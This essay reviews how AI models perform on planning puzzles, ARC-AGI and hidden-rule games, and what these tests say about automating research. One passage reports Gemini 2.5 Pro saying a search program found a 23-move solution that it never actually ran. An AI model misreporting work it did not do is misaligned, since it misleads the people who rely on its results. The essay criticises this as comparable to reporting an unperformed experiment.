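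Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 random 8-puzzles, ten from each of five difficulty bands, without letting them run code. They accepted any valid solution, however long. Each model tried the puzzles with three prompts. One gave only the rules, another added three worked examples, and the third solved the same examples with an explicit search that scored each position by the moves made so far plus the total distance of the tiles from their places.

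Models that failed got up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position they had reached. In some of these trials the prompt also explained the previous error, or explained it and gave the length of the shortest remaining solution. In a separate trial, an outside program listed the valid moves at each step and the model only had to choose one. These were the best results under any prompt:

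| Model | First attempt | With further attempts | With valid moves supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5-Thinking did best with the search prompt, but the same prompt made GPT-5-mini and Gemini worse. The extra attempts took a lot of time and moves. In its best condition, GPT-5-Thinking solved 34 puzzles, averaging 24 minutes and about 49 moves each, when 21 moves would have been enough. Gemini and GPT-5-mini both solved 18% of the puzzles without feedback on their errors, so they seem to have gained mainly from trying again with their progress saved.

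Schepanowski and Ling found that the models' success did not fall steadily as solutions got longer, as it should have if their only problem had been a fixed chance of error at each move. With the search prompt, GPT-5-Thinking did as well in two of the middle bands as in an easier one. They take this as a sign that poor planning and tracking mattered more than difficulty. But each band had only ten puzzles, so one more success adds ten percentage points, and chance could easily hide a moderate decline.

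The models did worse when they were given the valid moves and no longer had to work them out. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which counted as a failure. GPT-5-mini usually reached the 50-move limit. It made nearly 47 valid moves on average, but these brought the tiles only about six steps closer to their places. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when tracking the board is no longer the bottleneck.

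But each prompt in this trial showed only the current board, the valid moves and the last move, and asked for a single number in reply. The model had no record of earlier positions and nowhere to keep a plan between moves. An agent with these limits can slide three tiles round a two-by-two corner of the board, never undoing its last move, and return to its starting position after twelve moves without being able to tell.

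A perfect player would still succeed, because it could work out the best move afresh each time, so the result shows that the models could not do this reliably. It does not show that they would have failed if given both the valid moves and a history of the game. The fall from 30% to 0% can't be attributed to removing one difficulty, because the harness changed in several ways at once.

### The Tower of Hanoi

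The same question about length arose in a more famous dispute. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

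To move eight discs, the solver moves seven to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the seven onto it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Seven discs take 127 moves, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, publicised the results. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he wrote that Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc puzzle almost never, and that OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. He took this as support for his argument, which he had made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but fail outside it. Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with a computer in 1957, and Marcus thought that models that could not solve it had only a remote chance of reaching AGI.

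Critics replied that the larger puzzles tested how much a model could write. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about ten tokens a move, the fifteen-disc solution would need about 330,000 tokens, five times the limit of 64,000 that Schepanowski and Ling later set for each answer on the 8-puzzle. The eight-disc solution needs only about 2,550, so length alone does not explain the failures on that puzzle, unless a model used most of its tokens on reasoning before it began to answer.

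A fixed chance of error per move does not seem to explain them either. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so a model that succeeded 80% of the time with seven should succeed about 64% of the time with eight (0.8 × 0.8). If Claude's success rate with seven discs was anywhere near 80%, it fell much too sharply with eight to fit that pattern. Perhaps Claude became more error-prone as the list of moves grew, or stopped before the end. Mirzadeh told Marcus that the Apple team had also given models the algorithm, so they only had to follow it, and that this had not helped. That suggests the difficulty lay more in carrying out a long procedure than in discovering one.

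Critics found a plainer fault in another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With six pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, so failing it did not reveal a weakness in the model. Testers can avoid this mistake by first solving each puzzle with a program. Schepanowski and Ling used only 8-puzzles that had passed the even-number test.

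Marcus conceded that the argument has a weakness, since many people also make mistakes with eight discs. He answered that computers exist to do long, tedious tasks reliably, and that an AGI should combine this reliability with human adaptability. That is a reasonable demand of a finished system, but a person who can't list the 255 moves without a mistake may still be a good researcher.

Hanoi also makes a poor held-out task, because there is essentially one puzzle for each number of discs and solutions are widely available online. Commenters on Marcus's article reported correct answers from models with eight and nine discs, at least one accompanied by code, but these reports don't show whether the models worked out the solution or recalled it.

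### What changes when the agent can use code

Schepanowski and Ling did not allow code because a search program would do the planning for the model. That makes sense for testing what the model can do unaided. But forecasters of research automation want to know what agents can do with a computer, and such an agent can solve any 8-puzzle with a few dozen lines of code.

Even in 2025, success on Sotala's puzzle depended mostly on running code. In the comments on his post, readers reported that o1 and o3 had each solved it by writing a search program. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same algorithm and described it correctly but never ran it, then reported that the search had found a shortest solution of 23 moves. In research, this would be as serious as reporting an experiment that nobody had performed. It is also easier to catch than a mistake in a long chain of reasoning, because the harness records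 which programs the agent ran.

By early 2026 agents were completing software projects that would take people months, so they should easily be able to write a short search program. A forecaster would now learn almost nothing from seeing them pass with code allowed. Their performance without code is less certain. The strongest model in the 8-puzzle study was more than a year old by October 2026, and its 30% score is a poor guide to how its successors would do.

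Schepanowski and Ling think the unaided result still matters, because the models often presented a wrong solution with full confidence after an error they had not detected. They worry that agents will do the same in higher-stakes work. A researcher's agent can store its data in files and rerun its tests, so it need not keep track of everything unaided, as the puzzle models did. But no program will detect that the agent has misremembered why an earlier experiment was abandoned, and the agent could build weeks of work on that mistake.

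## ARC-AGI: grid puzzles with hidden test sets

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI so that training a model on many puzzles would help less than it does with 8-puzzles, which all follow the same rules. Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples and apply to a new grid.

Here is a small puzzle in the same style. The letters stand for red, blue, green and yellow cells, and the dots for black ones.

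| Row | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | R · · | · · R | · G G | G G · | B · · |
| Middle | R · · | · · R | · · G | G · · | B R · |
| Bottom | · B · | · B · | Y · · | · · Y | · · G |

Reversing each row, as a mirror does, fits both examples. The first example, where the red bar moves from the left edge to the right, would also fit a rule that slides every shape to the opposite side. But in the second example the green shape also flips, and sliding would not change its form. With each row reversed, the answer is "· · B" in the top row, "· R B" in the middle and "G · ·" at the bottom. Real puzzles use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells.

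### Why the puzzles resist memorisation

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. By this definition, a program that plays superb Go after millions of practice games might still be a very inefficient learner. To compare it fairly with a person, a tester must control for how much each already knows and how much each has practised.

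Chollet therefore limited the puzzles to knowledge that nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. Solving them takes no language or schooling. He wrote 1,000 of them by hand, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the answer to one does not give the answer to another. Each also has only a few examples, too few for a model to learn the rule by ordinary training.

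Chollet also kept some of the puzzles secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he set up with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and divides the puzzles into three sets. Anyone can study and train on the public set. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. These tests send the puzzles to the developers' servers, which creates a small risk of a leak. The foundation guards the fully private set more closely and uses it for competitions, where entrants submit programs without seeing the puzzles.

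### Versions 1 and 2

People find the first version easy. They spend about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle. The foundation reported in 2024 that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Computers did badly on these puzzles for years. In 2020 Chollet and colleagues held a competition that drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles. Its program tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, and most of the best entries over the next three years worked the same way. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, although developers had made their models vastly larger in between.

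Scores then rose quickly. An entry in the ARC Prize 2024 competition scored 53.5% using *test-time training*, in which a model trains briefly on each new puzzle's examples before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with far more computation. By November 2026, several leading models had reached 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

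Because the puzzles are so simple, Chollet thinks that a system that fails this version has almost no ability to adapt to anything new, and that one that passes has some of that ability, but perhaps very little. The foundation still held this view of failures in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version. The paper attributes the low scores of models that don't reason before answering to their reliance on patterns from their training data.

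Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, challenged this reading in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024). He showed GPT-4o each puzzle as both images and text and had it write about 8,000 short programs, each a guess at the rule. His software ran them all, kept those that turned every example input into the correct output, and applied one of them to the new grid. The method solved about half of the public evaluation puzzles and later a little over 40% of hidden ones, so memorised answers cannot account for most of its success.

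Greenblatt thought many of the remaining failures came from GPT-4o's poor vision. The model often misread the colours or shapes in larger grids, and a person who saw that badly would struggle with the puzzles too. It also made simple coding mistakes.

Chollet saw the result as support for an approach he had long recommended, in which a neural network guides a search through possible programs. He thought the search was what adapted to each new puzzle. But a blind search through all possible programs would almost never find the right one in 8,000 tries, so GPT-4o must often have had a fair idea of the rule, though it needed far more guesses than a person, who needs only a few. How much each contributed matters less to a forecaster, because either way GPT-4o's 5% score was a poor guide to what someone could build with it in about a week.

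Version 2 came out in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but made the rules more complicated, for example by combining several steps or giving a shape a meaning that the solver has to infer. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only the puzzles that people could solve. A typical puzzle took them about five minutes. o3 scored 3%. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, but by November 2026 ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

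### Practice on similar puzzles

A model can practise for hidden ARC puzzles without seeing them, as it can for random 8-puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times could cover most kinds of rule in the hidden puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened with both versions, whether or not developers intended it.

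Their main evidence is a remark in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers. The model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although nobody had told it that the puzzle came from ARC or which number meant which colour. This is good evidence that its training data contained ARC puzzles, but it does not show how much those puzzles raised its score.

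The 2025 competition results are more direct evidence that practice helps. The winning team, from Nvidia, used a model with only four billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. Using artificial training puzzles and test-time training, the team scored eight times as high as o3 had on version 2. ARC Prize had also reported that the o3 it tested on version 1 had trained on three-quarters of the public training puzzles; people need no such preparation.

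But practice cannot explain everything. Models that answered without reasoning still did badly on version 1 in March 2026, when ARC puzzles had been online for over six years. Reasoning therefore seems to have mattered, even if practice made it more effective on these grids. Separating the two effects would require comparing two leading models that differ only in whether they were trained on ARC-like puzzles, and nobody has published such a comparison.

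### Version 3: games without instructions

The third version replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

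The foundation tried to make practice less useful this time. It published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half semi-private and half fully private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. To check that two games were really different, the designers tested whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

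The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games, with ten people assigned to each game. Half of all attempts lasted less than about seven and a half minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level. When the foundation claims that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, so a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

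The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation sets a baseline *h*, roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A player who finishes in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. If people need 10 actions and an agent needs 100, the agent scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15. An agent that finishes only the first three levels, using twice the baseline number of actions on each, scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%. If it finishes all five at the same rate, it scores 25%. An agent can therefore score low either because it wins every game slowly or because it cannot get past the second level.

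When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In a 2025 contest on a few trial games, a simpler program had scored 12.58% by using a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, but both leading entries relied on trying many actions and hoping to win by chance. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores below 0.5% for both of those newer models on the semi-private games. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

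### Why one model had two scores

The harnesses differed mainly in what information they gave Astra from earlier actions. An ARC-AGI-3 game may take hundreds of actions, and the harness calls the model separately for each one. Anything the model learns from an action is lost unless the harness passes it to the next call.

OpenAI had found this problem in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. After each action, the foundation's harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 frames.

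OpenAI changed two settings without changing the model. One kept the private reasoning, and the other enabled *compaction*, which replaces older parts of a long record with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The foundation then ran Astra both ways, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the private reasoning and compact the record. These are the scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort:

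| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning effort. In the top row, where reasoning was switched off, Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to keep, so most of its gain probably came from a better record of the game. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

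To compare Astra with earlier models, a forecaster should use the 62.7% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played in the Standard harness. Comparisons with the launch scores are even less exact, because the foundation had since reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

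The 99.9% figure is the better measure of what Astra can do. Any customer can have it keep its reasoning, and a research agent without this feature would be badly handicapped. This also weakens the evidence from earlier failures. When models scored below 1% in March, the foundation attributed the gap partly to how they explored, revised their hypotheses and planned. They may well have been weak at all of these, but they were also working with much of their memory removed.

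With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The ARC Prize Foundation had expected agents to need more exploration than people even when they won. It now describes a pattern closer to all-or-nothing, in which leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% a day later. GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November. These scores cannot simply be compared with Astra's 62.7%, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses.

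It is harder to tell how much practice contributed to these gains. Developers could have generated thousands of look-alike games after the launch, and the foundation warned about this. In the harness experiments, the same model did much better with a better memory, so at least part of the improvement needed no new training. Knowing the public games also seems to be of limited use, since one competitor told ARC Prize that his results on them did not reliably predict his score on the hidden ones. But neither finding shows what OpenAI trained Astra on.

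Smaller models can score well on the first two versions of ARC-AGI and still do poorly on version 3. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on version 1, 81.7% on version 2 and 2.55% on version 3. The gap could come from practice on static grids, or from a real weakness in exploring or in handling a long record.

### Was it a problem of sight?

Greenblatt's explanation of GPT-4o's failures also applies to the games. A person sees an ARC-AGI-3 frame as a picture, but the harness gives the model thousands of symbols in rows. A model might reason well about the game and still fail to notice that two distant symbols belong to the same object.

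*DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, includes a small experiment with five extra games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five. It had scored 0.4% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games at launch.

The contrast exaggerates the effect of vision. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and finishing a level is less demanding than finishing it efficiently. Some ARC rules are inherently spatial, so the text versions removed some of the reasoning along with the visual perception. Short strings also take up far less space than 64-by-64 grids, which would have eased the memory problem that OpenAI found.

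The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that neither perception nor the text format was holding models back. It cites as clear evidence a harness built by researchers at Duke University, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, although the model received the same frames. But the harness let the model run Python code to extract information from earlier frames. Code can locate every red cell for a model that would miscount them unaided, so we would also expect this result if poor perception had been the problem. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the harness.

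Sol's and Astra's results are better evidence because the grids in their games stayed the same while the handling of memory changed, so poor perception of the grids cannot explain the points they gained from that change. Poor perception may still have contributed to older models' failures, and it was probably a large part of GPT-4o's trouble with static grids in 2024.

### What ARC has in common with research

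The static puzzles require finding a rule that fits a few observations, one ability that researchers use constantly. The games also require exploration, because a player has to decide what to try next, learn from the result and abandon a mistaken idea. The games are therefore closer than the static puzzles to the unfamiliar video game that Cotra proposed in 2023.

Astra's play sometimes looked like scientific modelling. It kept notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. ARC Prize also describes games in which Astra could write and run code. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added combat rules, and then a model of how the guards patrolled. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

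But every ARC-AGI-3 game has a rule that a person can discover in minutes, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. In AI research, training a model twice can give different results, so a researcher has to work out whether an improvement is real or due to chance. An experiment may also take weeks and a great deal of money, while a wasted move in a game uses up one action. The games also exclude, by design, the specialist knowledge that AI research depends on.

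A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal, but a designer has already chosen it, and the game signals when the player reaches it. So the games do not test research taste, and neither do the static puzzles. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have closed-ended goals and do not represent the real world's open-endedness. It did not claim that Astra was AGI, and it is considering how to test open-ended innovation next.

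TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports complaints that the model stopped during long tasks to ask strange questions, or repeated the same steps in a loop. The model's score on an independent index of coding agents was the same as GPT-6 Astra's. Users' complaints are weak evidence of how often these failures happen, but ARC-AGI-3's games could no longer have revealed them, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9%.

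## Hidden-rule games as miniature research

An ARC-AGI-3 player discovers a game's rules by experimenting, but it never has to state them. In a *hidden-rule game*, the agent's only task is to find the rule. It proposes an experiment, such as playing a card or listing three numbers, and learns the result, often only whether the card or numbers fit the rule. After a limited number of experiments, it must state the rule or predict new results, and a program checks its answer.

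Answers are simplest to check when the agent writes them in code. In *WILT* (2024), the agent can test up to 30 triples of numbers and must then write a Python function equivalent to the secret one. If the agent answers in English, the tester usually needs another language model to translate or judge the answer, which can make mistakes.

The design is older than language models. The psychologist Peter Wason published his 2-4-6 task in 1960. Robert Abbott designed the card game Eleusis in the 1950s to imitate scientific discovery. One player invents a secret rule for which cards are allowed, and the others work it out by playing cards and seeing which ones the first player accepts.

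### The 2-4-6 task

Wason's participants learned that 2-4-6 fitted a secret rule, and they proposed other triples to find out what it was. An experimenter answered yes or no to each one. Suppose a player's first guess is "even numbers that go up by two":

| Test | Fits her guess? | Experimenter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes |
| 20-22-24 | Yes | Yes |
| 100-102-104 | Yes | Yes |
| 1-2-3 | No | Yes |
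| 3-2-1 | No | No |

If she announces her guess after the third test, she will be wrong. Her fourth triple doesn't fit her guess but still gets a yes, so the guess is too narrow. The fifth suggests that order matters. The rule is any three numbers in increasing order.

Her first three tests could not help her tell the two rules apart, because even numbers that go up by two are also in increasing order. The answer would have been yes under either rule, so the likelihood ratio was 1. Relying on such tests is a form of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

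*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement, though 21 found it eventually. Those 6 had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

In 1987 the psychologists Klayman and Ha pointed out that testing examples that fit a guess is not always a mistake. Suppose a player guesses "any increasing numbers" when the secret rule is "increasing even numbers". She can discover her error by testing 1-2-3, which fits her guess but breaks the rule. Triples that don't fit her guess can't reveal the error, because they all break the rule too. The right test depends on whether the guess is too narrow or too broad, which the player does not know.

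### A pilot with ten rules

*Numberwang*, a pilot experiment from January 2025, gave 11 language models ten rules about lists of whole numbers. The easiest was Wason's rule. Others required an odd number of odd numbers, or a prime number of items. Each game began with three lists that fitted the rule, and the model could then test five more lists per round for up to 19 rounds. Claude 3.6 Sonnet checked the lists and judged the final answers, with instructions to be fairly lenient.

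The models found the rule in 12 of 110 games. Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four rules, OpenAI's o1-preview found three, five models found one each, and four found none. Claude's lead may be partly due to luck or to the prompt. It found only three rules when the researchers ran it again, and they had used mostly Claude to refine the prompt.

In about a quarter of cases, mostly with smaller models, the researchers' program could not read the output because it was in the wrong format. An average of two games per model ended this way. Even if the models had won all of these games, they would have found the rule in only about 31% of games, so formatting explains a minority of the failures.

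The models' main problem was choosing experiments. They were prompted to avoid confirmation bias and look for tests that could prove them wrong, but they did not do so consistently. They were also poor at revising hypotheses. When a result contradicted one, some models added special cases instead of dropping it.

One of o1-preview's failures illustrates Klayman and Ha's point. The rule was that the list must have a prime number of items. After four rounds, the model concluded that any list of two or more numbers satisfied the rule. This guess was too broad, so only a list that fitted the guess could have refuted it. A list of four numbers would have done so, and the model still had 15 rounds left.

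The pilot had no proper human comparison. About a fifth of Wason's participants got the rule right the first time they announced one, but his starting example, 2-4-6, was deliberately misleading, and the pilot's other nine rules were harder than his. The researchers played four informal rounds among themselves and won them all, in 2 to 11 turns.

A commenter suspected that the harness caused the poor results and suggested letting the model write each hypothesis as a program and check it against every earlier result. The commenter guessed that Claude 3.6 Sonnet could then find at least 70% of the 60 rules from which the researchers had drawn their ten. One of the researchers put the chance of reaching that score within a day or two at about 30%.

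The team planned a larger study that would run until April 2025. A program would invent small worlds and name everything in them with made-up words, so that no model could have read about them. For example, an object called a zorple might have a "zibblosity" that doubles when someone "splorficates" it, and the agent would have to discover this by experiment. No results from the study are known. In the comments, one of the researchers mentioned having no particular plans to publish an official benchmark and not wanting to help make models better at science.

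### Choosing experiments

Newer tests show in more detail how models choose what to try. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces Wason's numbers with categories of things. A game might begin with a bat, a seabird and a tarsier. All three are vertebrates, but the secret category is animals. A model that guesses "vertebrates" needs to try something else, such as three insects, because it will learn nothing by naming more vertebrates.

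Twelve models played 100 games each, with up to 20 turns per game. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, winning 75%, and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. No model that answers without first reasoning at length won more than 41%. Models that mostly tested examples fitting their own guesses did worse. Such examples made up 66% to 82% of the tests run by the models without lengthy reasoning, and 27% of those run by GPT-5.2-Chat.

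Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the games so that first guesses would usually be too narrow, which makes this kind of testing a handicap. The same kind of testing would do less harm in games where first guesses tend to be too broad.

A second copy of each model judged whether the examples the model tested fitted the secret category. A person checked one of these judgements per game, and most models were right 85% to 95% of the time. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the errors had no clear effect on who won. But if a model is right 90% of the time, a game with ten tests has a 65% chance of containing at least one wrong answer, and checking a single test will usually miss it. Bad feedback may therefore have caused more failures than the researchers could detect.

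Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether advice could reduce the bias, using number triples and older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one prompt, they told the model to reverse a property of its last triple, so after an increasing triple it might try a decreasing one. In another, they asked for two rules at once, one for the triples that fitted and one for those that did not. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%.

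So part of the failure was a habit that better instructions could change. The pilot's prompt had also warned against confirmation bias, with little effect. A concrete procedure may work better than a warning, or the pilot's models may have been too weak to follow either. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to work this way without the special prompts. The benefits extended beyond number triples to a different rule-finding task and to correcting mistakes in mathematics.

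Confirmation bias is only part of the explanation. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%, even though it ran far fewer tests that went against its own guess. Two smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern. Reasoning must have helped the models in some other way, perhaps by giving them better initial guesses.

### Forming and revising hypotheses

An agent can also fail by drawing poor conclusions from good data. To isolate this failure, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, first gave GPT-4o examples it had not chosen. The hidden systems were short programs, rules for generating strings of letters, and an equation for how much a buyer values a basket of goods. GPT-4o's scores stopped improving after about ten examples, while a standard statistical method, Bayesian inference, kept improving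 up to 100 examples.

GPT-4o did better when it could also choose its own tests. One system produced strings with some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. The model tried near misses such as ABCCCC and inferred from the rejections how the numbers of letters were related.

Geng and colleagues then showed another copy of GPT-4o the tests that the first copy had chosen, along with the results. The second copy did worse, which the researchers take as evidence that models benefit from testing their own ideas. But it also lacked the analysis that the first copy had written between tests, which could explain some of the difference.

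They also examined 20 failures for each kind of system, all from trials in which GPT-4o could not choose its tests. With the programs, 17 of the 20 failures came from needlessly complicated hypotheses. With the equation, 16 came from overlooking data the model already had. GPT-4o's weak step was therefore forming hypotheses about the programs, but using evidence to revise them for the equation.

These results come from a 2024 model, and the best later models seem less prone to overcomplicating their hypotheses. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published David Louapre's benchmark based on Eleusis. In one game, cards had to come in pairs of equal rank. Claude Haiku 4.5 included this rule in its hypothesis but added unnecessary conditions about suits and how often each rank could appear. The hypotheses of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were typically about as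 complicated as the real rules.

GPT-5.2-Chat, a strong model, still lost 25 of its category games. In 23 of them, it guessed at some point that the rule was about spelling, for example that all the names began with the same letter. These guesses may be more a result of losing than a cause, because a lost game runs for all 20 turns and gives the model more chances to make a strange guess. But a larger share of its guesses also overlapped only partly with the real category in lost games than in won games, and game length explains that less easily.

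Revision is harder when results vary by chance, as they do in *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its ten simulated settings include the spread of a disease, the growth of sea mammals and people's choices between money now and more money later. The agent runs up to ten experiments and then makes predictions. In a separate part of the test, it explains its findings to another model, which must make predictions from the explanation alone.

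Gandhi and colleagues rated each experiment by its *expected information gain*, the amount by which it should reduce uncertainty on average:

expected gain = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after

Suppose a 2-4-6 player is certain that the rule is either "even numbers that go up by two" or "any increasing numbers", and thinks they are equally likely. She has one *bit* of uncertainty, the amount that one evenly balanced yes-or-no question can remove. Testing 8-10-12 has an expected gain of zero, because it fits both rules and she already knows the answer. She would gain one bit by testing 1-2-3, which fits only the second rule, because she could work out the rule from either answer.

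GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments of the six models tested, but its revisions were often poor. Models often made better predictions when the prompt hid what the experiment was about. When told the subject, a model might assume, for instance, that a signal faded symmetrically around the centre of a map, and keep that assumption however many measurements it took. In the setting about money, GPT-4o's predictions got worse as it ran more experiments. Gandhi and colleagues ran each setting only five times, and the models they tested are now old, so these results are best treated as historical.

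### Knowing when to stop

An agent that has found the rule still has to decide when it is sure enough to announce it. Louapre built this decision into his scoring. His players have 30 turns to discover one of 26 rules, and on each turn they play a card and may also announce a rule. They lose one point for each turn they wait and two for each wrong announcement.

Suppose a model's current guess has probability *p* of being right. Announcing it saves one point with probability *p* and loses two with probability 1 − *p*. The expected gain is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, so the model should announce when *p* is above two-thirds.

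Most models misjudged *p* badly. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. At that rate, each announcement loses 1.4 points on average. The models limited their losses by rarely announcing anything when their confidence was below 80%.

GPT-5.2 Pro had the opposite problem. After reaching the right answer, it waited an average of 4.6 turns before submitting it. It finished fifth, although its confidence was the most accurate and it eventually found the rule in 97% of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro won with an average of 17.3 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0.

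Whether this caution is a fault depends on the penalty for being wrong. If a wrong announcement lost ten points, a model should wait until its confidence reached 91%, and GPT-5.2 Pro's caution would look sensible. A false research result can waste months of other people's work, so for a forecaster the 97% is more informative than fifth place. Louapre did not test people, so nobody knows how a good human player would score.

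That success rate also means that finding a simple rule by experiment was no longer hard for the best models. The category games left more room for improvement, but the best model on them, GPT-5.2-Chat, was well behind GPT-6 Astra by late 2026.

### How close the games are to research

AI researchers face something like the 2-4-6 task whenever an experiment succeeds. Suppose a model improves after a researcher adds new training data and also trains it for longer. If she credits the data and repeats the experiment to check, she will probably see the same improvement whether or not she is right. To test her explanation, she needs to train the model for longer without the new data. An agent that never thinks to do this will draw false conclusions from experiments it ran correctly.

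But these games, like ARC-AGI-3, give the agent its question, and they also guarantee that a short answer exists. Louapre's prompt told the models that the rules were usually simple enough to state in one sentence. A player can then safely distrust any complicated explanation. In research, a complicated explanation may be correct, because an improvement may come from several small causes at once.

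The games also fix the kind of experiment in advance. A 2-4-6 player can only propose triples, while a researcher may have to invent a new way of measuring something. Gandhi and colleagues concede that their settings have this limitation and leave out the cost of experiments. Most of the other games also lack the random variation of real results, which Geng and colleagues concede is true of theirs.

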